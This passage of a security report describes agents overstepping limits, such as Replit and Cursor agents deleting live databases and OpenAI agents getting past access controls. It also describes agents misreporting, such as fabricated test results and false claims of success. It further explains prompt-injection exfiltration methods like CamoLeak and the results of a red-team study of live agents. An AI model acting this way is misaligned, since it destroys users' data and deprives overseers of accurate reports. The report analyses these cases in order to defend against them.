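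SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that Mayraz put instructions in hidden comments and obtained cloud access keys and details of unfixed vulnerabilities. Underhill (2025) points out in *CamoLeak* that Copilot Chat works with the permissions of the person asking the question. This made it a confused deputy, because an attacker with no access to a private repository could leave a comment for someone who had access, and Copilot would read the repository on the attacker's behalf.

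GitHub restricted where its web pages could load images from, but Mayraz got around the rules by using GitHub's own infrastructure, which the rules allowed. A list of trusted destinations is therefore safe only if none of them can pass data on to someone else. On August 14, 2025, GitHub turned off all images in Copilot Chat, according to a timeline from the vendor MintMCP. Legit Security published its findings on October 8.

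Some reports of CamoLeak described this disclosure as an attack. VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* blames hackers in its headline, but it was Mayraz who extracted the data. The article also labels the flaw CVE-2025-59145, which MITRE's *CVE-2025-59145* (2025) lists as malware in color-name, a small JavaScript package. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies CamoLeak as an AI incident, although part of its reasoning refers only to potential harm. Attack counts based on such lists could include disclosures like this one unless someone checks each entry.

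Microsoft disclosed a different Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on August 12, 2025. It affected Copilot in Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger programming environment, and could let an attacker run code on the programmer's machine. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* traces it to Copilot's ability to change project files, including an editor settings file, without the user's approval. If an agent can write to the file that controls its approvals, an injection can switch them off. Microsoft scored the flaw at 7.8, and a successful attack required some action by the user. Visual Studio 2022 was vulnerable from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773*.

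Microsoft judged exploitation of this flaw "less likely" and knew of no cases, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also listed exploitation as "none".

More disclosures followed in 2026:

| Flaw | Published | Effect | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-21518 | February 10 | Bypass of a security feature in Copilot and VS Code | 8.8 High |
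| CVE-2026-23653 | April | Disclosure of information by an attacker who already has some access | 6.5 Medium |
| CVE-2025-66389 | June 22 | Copilot could read files outside the workspace folder without approval | 7.5 High |
| CVE-2026-41109 | July | Bypass of a security feature in Copilot and Visual Studio | 8.8 High |
| CVE-2026-81380 | September 8 | Disclosure of information from Copilot and VS Code | 5.3 Medium |

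The security company STAR Labs reproduces Microsoft's ratings for three of these in *CVE-2026-21518* (2026), *CVE-2026-23653* (2026) and *CVE-2026-41109* (2026). Microsoft had an official fix for each and knew of no exploitation. In *Copilot Code Slip Enables Remote Execution Risk (CVE-2026-21256)*, PointGuard AI describes another February flaw, which could let an attacker run code through Copilot in Visual Studio, but found no confirmed widespread exploitation.

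Most of Microsoft's descriptions are a single sentence about "command injection", a general term for outside text that becomes part of a command. They don't establish that the text passed through a language model, so these flaws shouldn't all be counted as prompt injections. Two are more clearly linked to prompt injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, names indirect prompt injection as a way to steal the files that Copilot could read. It lists Copilot 1.372.0 as affected but doesn't give a fixed version. For the September flaw, Action1's *CVE-2026-81380* explains that an attacker might manipulate Copilot's agent mode into sending out workspace data and environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys. Microsoft fixed the flaw in VS Code 1.136.2, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-81380* (2026).

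All the flaws in the table concern Copilot in an editor on a programmer's own machine. They don't show that the Copilot cloud agent, which runs in GitHub's sandbox, had the same weaknesses.

### Flaws in LangChain and LangGraph

Attackers can also target the code that surrounds the model. LangChain and LangGraph save prompts, replies and the state of paused agents. To save an object, a program turns it into text (serialization), and to load it again, the program turns the text back into an object (deserialization). If an attacker has influenced the text, they may be able to choose what the program creates when it loads it.

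LangChain had a flaw of this type, CVE-2025-68664. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a reserved label. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the functions that saved data didn't check whether a user's data contained the same label. When LangChain loaded the data, it could treat the user's text as one of its own objects. An attacker could use this to obtain secrets from environment variables.

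The user didn't have to supply the data directly. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) explains that a prompt injection could make a model include the dangerous data in its reply, which LangChain then saved and reloaded during routine work such as streaming or logging. LangChain's advisory identified 12 such vulnerable paths. The patch fixed the label check, restricted the types of object that LangChain will rebuild, and stopped it from reading secrets from the environment by default.

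LangGraph's library for saving an agent's state had a related flaw, CVE-2025-64439. When its usual storage format failed, the library switched to an older one, and loading data in the older format could run Python code. Docker's *CVE-2025-64439* explains that an attacker first had to make the application save data in that format. OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) lists 3.0.0 as the fixed version.

CVE-2025-67644 was an SQL injection flaw in the part of LangGraph that stores saved states in SQLite, a small database. The code handled search values safely but inserted field names directly into the database command. An application was vulnerable only if it accepted field names from untrusted users, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025). In such an application, an attacker could read other users' conversations.

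The severity of that flaw depends partly on how a company uses LangGraph. GitHub scored it 7.3, assuming an attacker with local access and low privileges (OSV, *CVE-2025-67644*, 2025). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.8 (cve.yack.one, *CVE-2025-67644*). Tokarev's example is a company web service that employees use to look up their own conversations. An attacker could reach such a service over the network, so both scores may understate the risk there.

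CVE-2026-34070 was a path traversal flaw in older LangChain functions that load prompts from files. In a path traversal, a file path supplied from outside leads a program to a file it was never meant to open. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34070*, the flaw affects only applications that pass on prompt settings influenced by a user, and exposes only files with certain extensions, such as .txt, .json and .yaml. Many programs keep credentials in files of those types, so the limit on extensions gives less protection than it may seem to.

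Tokarev, whose employer Cyera sells data security software, writes that these flaws could drain data from "any enterprise LangChain deployment". That claim is too broad, because the path traversal and the SQL injection each require an application that accepts a particular kind of input from users, and many don't. He also counts CVE-2025-68664 among his team's discoveries, but The Hacker News notes that another company, Cyata, had shared details of it in December 2025.

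### A disabled block in AutoGPT

The AutoGPT platform included `BlockInstallationBlock`, a development tool that could write Python code to the server and run it. Its developers had marked the block as disabled, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24780*, the platform's interfaces for running single blocks didn't check that mark, so any logged-in user could run it. On a self-hosted platform with the default sign-up setting, a stranger could create an account and do the same. If sign-up was turned off, an attacker needed an existing account.

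AutoGPT fixed this in January 2026, but only for users who ran the block directly. A user could still place the disabled block inside a workflow, and the platform would run it. OSV's *CVE-2026-26020* (2026), published in February, describes this second flaw. Disabling the block could work as a capability gate only if AutoGPT enforced it on every route to the block.

The January and February flaws had the same effect and the same underlying severity ratings. Their scores differ because only the January score, 8.6, was adjusted to reflect that no exploit beyond a proof of concept was known. Neither flaw required a language model to do anything, and neither record concerns AutoGPT Classic.

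| Flaw | Software | Class | What an attacker needed | Effect | CVSS | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | LangGraph checkpoint library | Unsafe deserialization | A way to make the application save data in an older format | Running code on the server | 7.4 High | 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | LangGraph SQLite checkpoint library | SQL injection | An application that accepted untrusted names of search fields | Reading saved conversations | 7.3 High | 3.0.1 |
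| CVE-2025-68664 | LangChain core | Unsafe deserialization | Influence over data that LangChain saved and reloaded | Theft of keys and other secrets | 9.3 Critical | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2026-34070 | LangChain core | Path traversal | An application that accepted prompt settings from users | Reading certain types of file | 7.5 High | 1.2.22 |
| CVE-2026-24780 | AutoGPT platform | Missing authorization check | An account | Running code on the server | 8.6 High | Beta 0.6.44 |
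| CVE-2026-26020 | AutoGPT platform | Missing authorization check | An account | Running code on the server | 9.4 Critical | Beta 0.6.48 |

### Disclosure and known exploitation

CISA labels the exploitation of a vulnerability as "none", "poc" (a proof of concept exists) or "active". It chose "poc" for CVE-2025-68664 and, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026), for CVE-2026-34070. The records for the LangGraph and AutoGPT flaws list no attacks.

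This is limited evidence of safety because CISA assigned both LangChain labels within a day of publication, so they can't reflect anything that happened later. Victims may also not notice this kind of theft, or not disclose it.

Attackers can move quickly once a flaw is public. The Hacker News reported that in March 2026 they began exploiting a critical flaw in Langflow, another tool for building agents, within 20 hours of its disclosure. Langflow's flaw was easier to exploit than AutoGPT's because it let people run code without logging in.

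### Patches and runtime controls

Tokarev rightly calls the LangChain and LangGraph flaws "Classic AppSec bugs", or familiar application security mistakes. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent SQL injection and path traversal, and a patch removes the flaw completely. Most runtime controls would not have stopped these attacks. The SQL injection occurred in a search of saved conversations, which involved no tool call that a per-call rule or a person could block. In AutoGPT, a human user with an account could carry out the attack without a model proposing any action.

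Patching can be slow, though. Many companies use LangChain only because it comes inside another product. Red Hat's Ansible Automation Platform, OpenShift AI and OpenShift Lightspeed all inherited the path traversal flaw. By mid-July 2026, more than three months after publication, MITRE's record listed fixes for specific versions of the first two products but none for OpenShift Lightspeed. LangChain's developers also had to add the fix to the older 0.3 line, according to a test record from CodSpeed, a service that measures software performance.

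Advice for avoiding one flaw can expose users to another. Red Hat tells customers to replace the old prompt-loading functions with LangChain's newer functions for saving and loading. CVE-2025-68664 affected those newer functions, so the advice is safe only on a version that includes the December patch.

Language models have also given attackers a new way to exploit old bugs. A developer may carefully check everything that users type but still trust the model's reply, which an attacker may have shaped through an email or a web page. Treating the model's output as untrusted input would have blocked that route to exploiting CVE-2025-68664, even before anyone discovered the bug.

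Until a patch arrives, least privilege and sandboxes can limit the damage. An attacker who steals secrets from LangChain's environment gets whatever keys the deployer put there, and a key that works for one service and has a spending limit is far less useful than one that controls the company's cloud account. A sandbox that contains only the application's own files would have reduced what an attacker could read through the path traversal, though it wouldn't have protected passwords stored in those files.

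The SQL injection is harder to contain this way. SQLite has no user accounts, so it can't stop one customer's search from reaching another customer's conversations. The deployer would have to keep each customer's data in a separate database.

If an attacker exploits the flaws in LangGraph and AutoGPT that let them run code, a sandbox and an outbound firewall could keep them from reaching other machines or sending data to an outside address. These controls wouldn't protect what the server already holds. On a platform that connects to users' Gmail and Stripe accounts, access to those accounts may be worth more to an attacker than the server itself.

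Controls would also have helped more against some of Copilot's flaws than others. A sandbox around the whole editor would have limited which files Copilot could read through CVE-2025-66389, but a sandbox around only terminal commands might not have, because the flaw was in one of Copilot's own tools. Human approval would not have helped against CamoLeak, because displaying an image doesn't trigger an approval prompt.

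Runtime controls matter most against prompt injection because no patch removes it. GitHub could close the image channel in Copilot Chat, but the model behind it can still follow a stranger's instructions. A rule that allows payouts only to verified accounts would block a payout to the attacker's account regardless of why the model proposed it. Mellafe Zuvic points out that the same rule would work if someone had tampered with the model. The rule would not stop the agent from misreporting its actions to its owner, because it checks tool calls and not the text of the agent's replies.

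## What has gone wrong in practice?

Coding agents have deleted live databases and people's personal files, usually during ordinary work with no attacker involved. Most of the documented incidents involve agents such as Replit, Cursor and Claude Code. Two involve GitHub Copilot, each based on a single user's account, and none of the incidents below involves LangChain or AutoGPT. The incidents with other agents are still relevant because those agents run the same kind of loop as these three.

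### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tested Replit in July 2025. Replit's agent writes and runs software from typed descriptions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, during which nothing in the live system should change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent ran commands anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Both figures come from Lemkin's own posts.

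In effect, the freeze was only an instruction. The agent could still write to the live database, and nothing outside the model blocked the deletion. To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to remove that access or block the agent's commands until Lemkin lifted the freeze.

The agent also gave Lemkin false information. The AI Incident Database entry *SaaStr* lists fabricated test results, fake data and an incorrect claim that he could not roll the system back. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data. The agent's claim could easily have stopped him from trying. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature and its effect on databases.

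### PocketOS, April 2026

An unusually full account of a deletion comes from Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24. By Crane's account, it happened in four steps:

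1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It searched for another credential and found an API token, a key that lets software give commands to a service, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. The agent used the token to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, telling it to delete a storage volume.
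4. The volume held the live database. Railway deleted it within nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

The token worked for every operation in Railway's API, including deletion, and Crane says Railway never warned him of this. The API also required no confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted volumes immediately, according to the Railway blog post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). AutoGPT's disabled block failed in a similar way, because the control covered one route to an action but not another.

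The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, though Stripe kept billing them. By April 27 Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. It then applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and said it would reassess what each token can do.

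Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He is mostly right, though his account reads like one side of a dispute, and he had already contacted lawyers when he wrote it. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules, but the model received these rules as text. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and Replit's freeze supports the same conclusion. But his own company left a token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway.

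When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Landymore warns in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's story relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation, but it may not describe what led to the deletion. The request the agent sent to Railway is better evidence.

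### More access than the task needed

Amazon disputes that its AI caused a similar incident. Four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which interrupted the system for 13 hours, according to their account as relayed by The Decoder. The outage mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Standard reports that AWS called the outage a brief event and told Reuters that the cause was "misconfigured access controls—not AI".

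Both explanations can be true. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. An engineer gave the agent too much access, and Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage. But the agent also played a part, because the permissions did no harm until Kiro chose a drastic action that they allowed.

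In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups saved only part of the data. Antipov presents the loss as a lesson in what can happen when an agent has unrestricted rights. The mistake was harmful only because the agent could delete data from both databases.

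*The Day AI Went Rogue*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, retells a similar complaint about Copilot, which a user called MashEdutech made on GitHub's forum on May 2, 2026. The user had asked Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a fix on the local machine only, but it allegedly ran a series of destructive commands on the live system. This is a second-hand account of one person's claim and has not been independently confirmed, so it is weak evidence. If the claim is accurate, the instruction to work only on the local machine failed to restrict Copilot, just as Lemkin's freeze failed to restrict Replit.

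### Commands that reached the wrong files

An agent can also choose a reasonable action but apply it in the wrong place. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to change `$HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access and were running it without a sandbox or automatic review. A sandbox would have greatly limited what the model could delete.

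Windows users have reported losing files to AI agents. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, so deleting through one can empty a location that doesn't appear in the command. In *CRITICAL BUG*, an unverified complaint on Google's developer forum, a user says Google's agent Antigravity misread a path and aimed a cleanup command at the whole C: drive instead of a project subfolder. The user had automatic execution switched on and believed this was the default.

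Human approval may not catch such errors. *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a deleted Documents folder. A reply that appears to come from Cursor's staff explains that a chain of commands can look like harmless copying but end with a deletion. One misplaced quotation mark can send that deletion to a different folder. A person approving the chain may notice only the copying, or may read the intended path while Windows interprets it differently. The reply says that Cursor already tracks similar reports.

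Approval can't prevent damage when the user has turned it off. The security company Adversa AI describes a June 2025 case in which a user ran a routine software migration in Cursor's "YOLO mode", which skips approval of each command. The agent tried to delete some old files and failed, then deleted everything on the computer, including Cursor itself. AutoGPT Classic's continuous mode and Copilot CLI's `--allow-all` option remove the same kind of check, so their users could suffer the same loss.

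Copilot's other reported incident was milder. In July 2025, its agent mode deleted a developer's secrets (stored passwords and keys). In *GitHub Copilot Agent Mode*, anchildress1 (2025) says it took three days to find them and advises against leaving Copilot unattended.

| Agent and date | Access it held | What it did | Harm | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Write access to a live database | Deleted records during a code freeze | Data missing until a rollback | Enforcement of the freeze |
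| Copilot agent mode, July 2025 (user's account) | A developer's project | Deleted stored secrets | Three days spent finding them | Supervision of the agent |
| Kiro, December 2025 (disputed) | Its operator's permissions, broader than expected | Deleted and recreated an environment | 13-hour interruption | Narrower permissions and a second person's approval |
| Cursor at PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for all of Railway's API | Deleted a storage volume | Three months of records missing for about three days | A restricted token, and confirmation or delay before deletion |
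| Copilot, May 2026 (alleged) | A live system | Ran destructive commands after a request for a local fix | Damage to the live system | Separation of local work from the live system |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Unrestricted rights | Destroyed a live database it took for a test one | Partial loss of data | Restricted access to the live database |
| Codex, July 2026 | Full access to users' computers | Deleted personal folders | Lost files | A sandbox or automatic review |

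### Two weeks with live agents

People usually write incident reports after the damage, when it can be hard to establish what the agent received and did. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Agents of Chaos* by running six agents of their own and recording the conversations. They invited 20 AI researchers to use the agents, and to try to break them, over two weeks.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging services, files and a command line. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a separate virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Inside its machine, an agent could use any tool and rewrite its own operating instructions. The virtual machine served as a sandbox, but there was hardly any other runtime control. It protected the researchers' own computers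 but not the owners' email, because the agents were supposed to use that.

In the paper's most striking disclosure, a researcher needed only a few messages to get other people's emails from Ash, an agent he didn't own. He told Ash he was short of time and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned a file of 124 records with senders, subjects and message numbers, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the text of the messages, Ash supplied nine unrelated emails in full. Ash had become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. A check outside the model on who was asking would have stopped both requests.

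The agents refused some requests, but often complied when the same request was worded differently or made in another setting. Shapira and colleagues put invented personal details into a mailbox handled by an agent called Jarvis. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it revealed that number and a bank account number. In another test, a researcher changed his Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the trick in a channel where it had already been talking to him, because his user ID hadn't changed. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and settings files, and let him reassign administrative access.

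Other attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags. Other agents refused to forge an email's sender or to edit stored messages directly. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures can happen, which takes only one example, and they didn't record every failed attack. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. The results also come from a prototype with far looser settings than a careful company would choose.

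Later papers have made the study sound more alarming than it is. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026), which proposes an agent control system called RiskGate, describes the study's main results as "eleven failure case studies". In one of the 11, two agents successfully helped each other download a research paper. Another concerns a model provider that cut off replies on politically sensitive topics, which has little to do with an agent's access.

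### Runaway repetition

Marín and Chaudhary also cite "infinite loops lasting nine days". The loop was real, but the researchers caused it deliberately. In the first of their four attempts, Ash checked its files for changes, found that nothing more was happening and stopped after about three minutes. In the third, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but sorted out the confusion in about six minutes.

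In the fourth attempt, a researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and they did so for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, which costs very little. The agents were following their instructions, so the fault lay in the system, which let someone other than the owner start an open-ended task at the owner's expense.

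The second attempt is more worrying because the request was closer to ordinary work. Asked to monitor a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down, but it left the first two running.

A step limit like LangChain's might not have stopped either problem. It counts the steps in one run of the agent's loop, and a background program keeps going after that run ends. In the exchange between Ash and Flux, each new message could start a new run that ended well below the limit. Stopping this kind of repetition requires a cap on total spending or messages over time, plus a way to find and stop programs that an agent has left running.

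Repetition can exhaust other resources too. A researcher sent an agent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. The agent was also keeping a growing record of their conversations. The mail server stopped working, and the agent had not told its owner that storage was running out.

### False reports of success

When an agent reports the wrong outcome, its owner may not look for the damage. An attacker can cause this deliberately, as when a compromised assistant left the contract email out of its summary, but Ash misreported an outcome without being tricked into hiding anything. A researcher had emailed Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its whole email setup, which she had approved twice, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message in his account at the email provider.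 The reset had instead disabled Ash's own mail access, which the owner had to set up again by hand.

Agents also make promises they can't keep. During a long argument with researchers, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but it had no way to block messages and answered each new person who wrote. Crane cites a complaint from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted a critical bug in how the software enforced Plan Mode, a control outside the model that should limit the agent to reading until the user approves.

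Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the IT company NormCyber, thinks such false reports also occur in business deployments. He says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent may delete data or bypass a control and then report that everything went fine, but he gives no figures. He advises checking results against system records instead of the agent's summary. That would have exposed Ash's error, and the owner did find the message when he looked in the mailbox himself.

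### Late detection

Crane alerted Railway publicly within 10 minutes of the PocketOS deletion, too late to stop it, because it had taken nine seconds. The loss of a live database is hard to overlook because the business stops working, whereas unauthorized reading leaves the files in place and is much easier to miss.

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. According to Infosecurity Magazine, nobody notified Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, until September 10, 84 days later.

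The UK AI Security Institute reacted much faster to an incident in one of its own tests. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's human maintainer to accept it. The institute's monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

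| Event | What the time measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Until the founder alerted Railway | Within 10 minutes |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Until staff contained the incident | Within an hour |
| Copilot's deletion of secrets | Until the developer found them | Three days |
| Australian portal | From access to notification of the agency | 84 days |

Infosecurity Magazine contrasts the British and Australian cases to argue that visibility helps organizations respond quickly. This is plausible, since someone who sees an agent sending data out can cut the connection before it sends more. But the two cases can't prove that monitoring made the difference.

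The British team was running a test, so it was presumably watching for bad behavior and could switch the agent off. Services Australia controlled neither the agent nor the computers it ran on. Data leaving through Tor is also an obvious warning sign, whereas an agent reading files on a government website may look like any other visitor. The two times also measure different things. OpenAI could have noticed the access well before anyone told the agency, in which case part of the 84 days was a delay in disclosure that better detection would not have shortened.

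It's also unclear how much harm accumulated during those 84 days, because the agent may have opened the files in a few minutes and never returned. Earlier notice would have let the agency close the gap and check what the agent had seen, but it could not have undone the access. Measuring the effect of monitoring would require comparing many similar incidents with and without it, all timed the same way.

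In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got past controls on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". An organization can record everything its agents do and still fail to detect a breach before the victim does. Because the Hugging Face breach happened during a laboratory evaluation, it gives little indication of what a company's support or coding agent would normally do.

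### Which incidents become public

Dramatic deletions of data are probably overrepresented in public reports of agent failures. They are easy to describe, and the people affected often have an audience or want a company to respond. An agent that copies one wrong number into a thousand invoices may cause more damage, but people may not notice the error or connect it to the agent.

Companies also have reasons to leave AI out of the explanation. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reported that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was user error. Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the full records, and a smaller company's internal documents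 would probably never reach a newspaper.

Adversa AI, which compiled a list of losses caused by coding agents, sells AI security and so has a reason to emphasize the danger. ITPro writes that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating "tens of thousands" of breaches involving their agents, but gives no source for the number. The figure shouldn't be used as an estimate until someone publishes evidence for it.

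Incident databases inherit these problems because they collect what others publish. The AI Incident Database attaches five reports to the Replit deletion, but the story rests largely on Lemkin's posts. Its *Railway API* entry attaches three reports to the PocketOS case, where Crane is the main witness. Articles that rely on the same source don't independently confirm an event. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has a summary, marked as AI-generated, that reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but the entry doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data.

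LangChain is especially likely to be missing from such records because it is often built into other companies' products. If a hospital's scheduling assistant built on LangChain booked the wrong treatment, reports would name the hospital or the assistant, and the investigators might be the only people who knew which library it used. Customers recognize Replit and Cursor, so users who complain about those products are more likely to name them.

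None of the incidents here links LangChain, AutoGPT or Copilot to a patient injury or a confirmed financial loss. Such harm may still have occurred, because these are only a handful of widely reported cases and confidentiality keeps many details private, particularly in healthcare and finance. The cases also don't show which agent is safest. Cursor appears in them more often than Copilot, but no one can calculate incident rates without knowing how many tasks each has carried out and with what access.

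## Which controls can stop a harmful action?

A fixed rule outside the model can stop a harmful call after the model proposes it, as long as someone has written the rule and every route to the action passes through it. Other controls limit the damage when no rule fits. Narrow credentials and sandboxes restrict what a call can reach, spending limits cap repeated losses, and delays or backups make some actions reversible. Human approval often protects less than it seems to, because people who see many approval requests tend to accept nearly all of them. Most of the measurements below come from people testing their own controls in simulations.

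### The payout call at a policy check

In Mellafe Zuvic's test, LangChain changed a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, but his control, ScopeGate, refused the same call. It checks each call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs, using fixed rules that the operator wrote beforehand. Each call goes through five stages:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for the tool in the operator's policy and refuses any tool that isn't there. The policy includes `update_payout_account`, because merchants do sometimes change banks, so the call continues.
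2. **Authorization.** ScopeGate compares restricted arguments with lists of allowed values. The only verified account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`, so it refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount of a payment or refund must be an ordinary number between zero and the operator's maximum. With a maximum of $100, a $40 refund continues and a $40,000 refund stops.
4. **Idempotency.** An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Payment software achieves this with a key, a unique label for each intended payment. If the connection drops and the agent sends the $40 refund again, the payment service recognizes the label and doesn't pay twice. ScopeGate refuses a call that needs a key and has none.
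5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage. It also refuses a call if the check itself breaks down.

Trusted software has to supply the idempotency key, since a model that generated a new key for each attempt would defeat the protection. ScopeGate checks only that the key is present, so the payment service still has to detect repeated keys.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. He then had the model GLM-5.2 attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds, giving the model the reason for each refusal so it could adapt. Twenty-nine of the model's attempts were unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. The others were malformed or harmless. In a separate test, ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate calls.

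These samples are too small to establish much. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate after zero failures in *n* independent trials could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is about 6% for 48 trials, 10% for 29 and 30% for 10. If ScopeGate refused a fifth of legitimate calls, it would still have about an 11% chance of passing the 10-trial test.

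Even those limits assume random samples, but Mellafe Zuvic chose the 48 calls himself, and a single model produced the 29. ScopeGate follows fixed rules and gives the same answer to the same call every time, so the real uncertainty is whether an attacker can find a kind of call that Mellafe Zuvic didn't think of. In his tests, he found one such gap in the money check of an earlier prototype and fixed it.

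ScopeGate can't detect a mistaken call that satisfies every rule, such as a $40 refund for goods that arrived in perfect condition. It also depends on its lists, so when the merchant really does change banks, someone has to verify the new account and add it before the agent can use it. This is slower, but it means a person rather than the model decides whether to trust the account.

### Credentials that fit the task

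The service that receives a request can enforce a credential's limits even if the agent's own software checks nothing. At PocketOS, the agent found a token created for managing web domains, and Railway accepted it for deleting a storage volume. If the token had been limited to managing domains, Railway would have rejected the request.

Dantuluri and Sundi built an authorization broker, a program that issues credentials to agents and checks each tool call against them. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the broker issues a new credential that covers only that part, works only for the receiving agent and soon expires. The receiving agent can't add permissions, because any change invalidates the credential's signature. Withdrawing a credential also disables any derived from it.

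Tests of the broker covered 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. When all the agents shared one broad credential, a compromised sub-agent could take any of the 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could take a mean of 1.5, all within the task it had received. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. The broker also withstood 11 direct attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged credentials in an automated test.

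Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of both the tasks and the environment, so the gap between 1.5 and 8,100 is less impressive than it looks. They acknowledge this and emphasize the sounder point that a narrow credential's reach doesn't grow when a company adds systems. The test used no live model, and they haven't yet connected the broker to LangGraph or the other frameworks they examined. Because they have a commercial interest and haven't released their code, the results are best read as evidence that the design can work.

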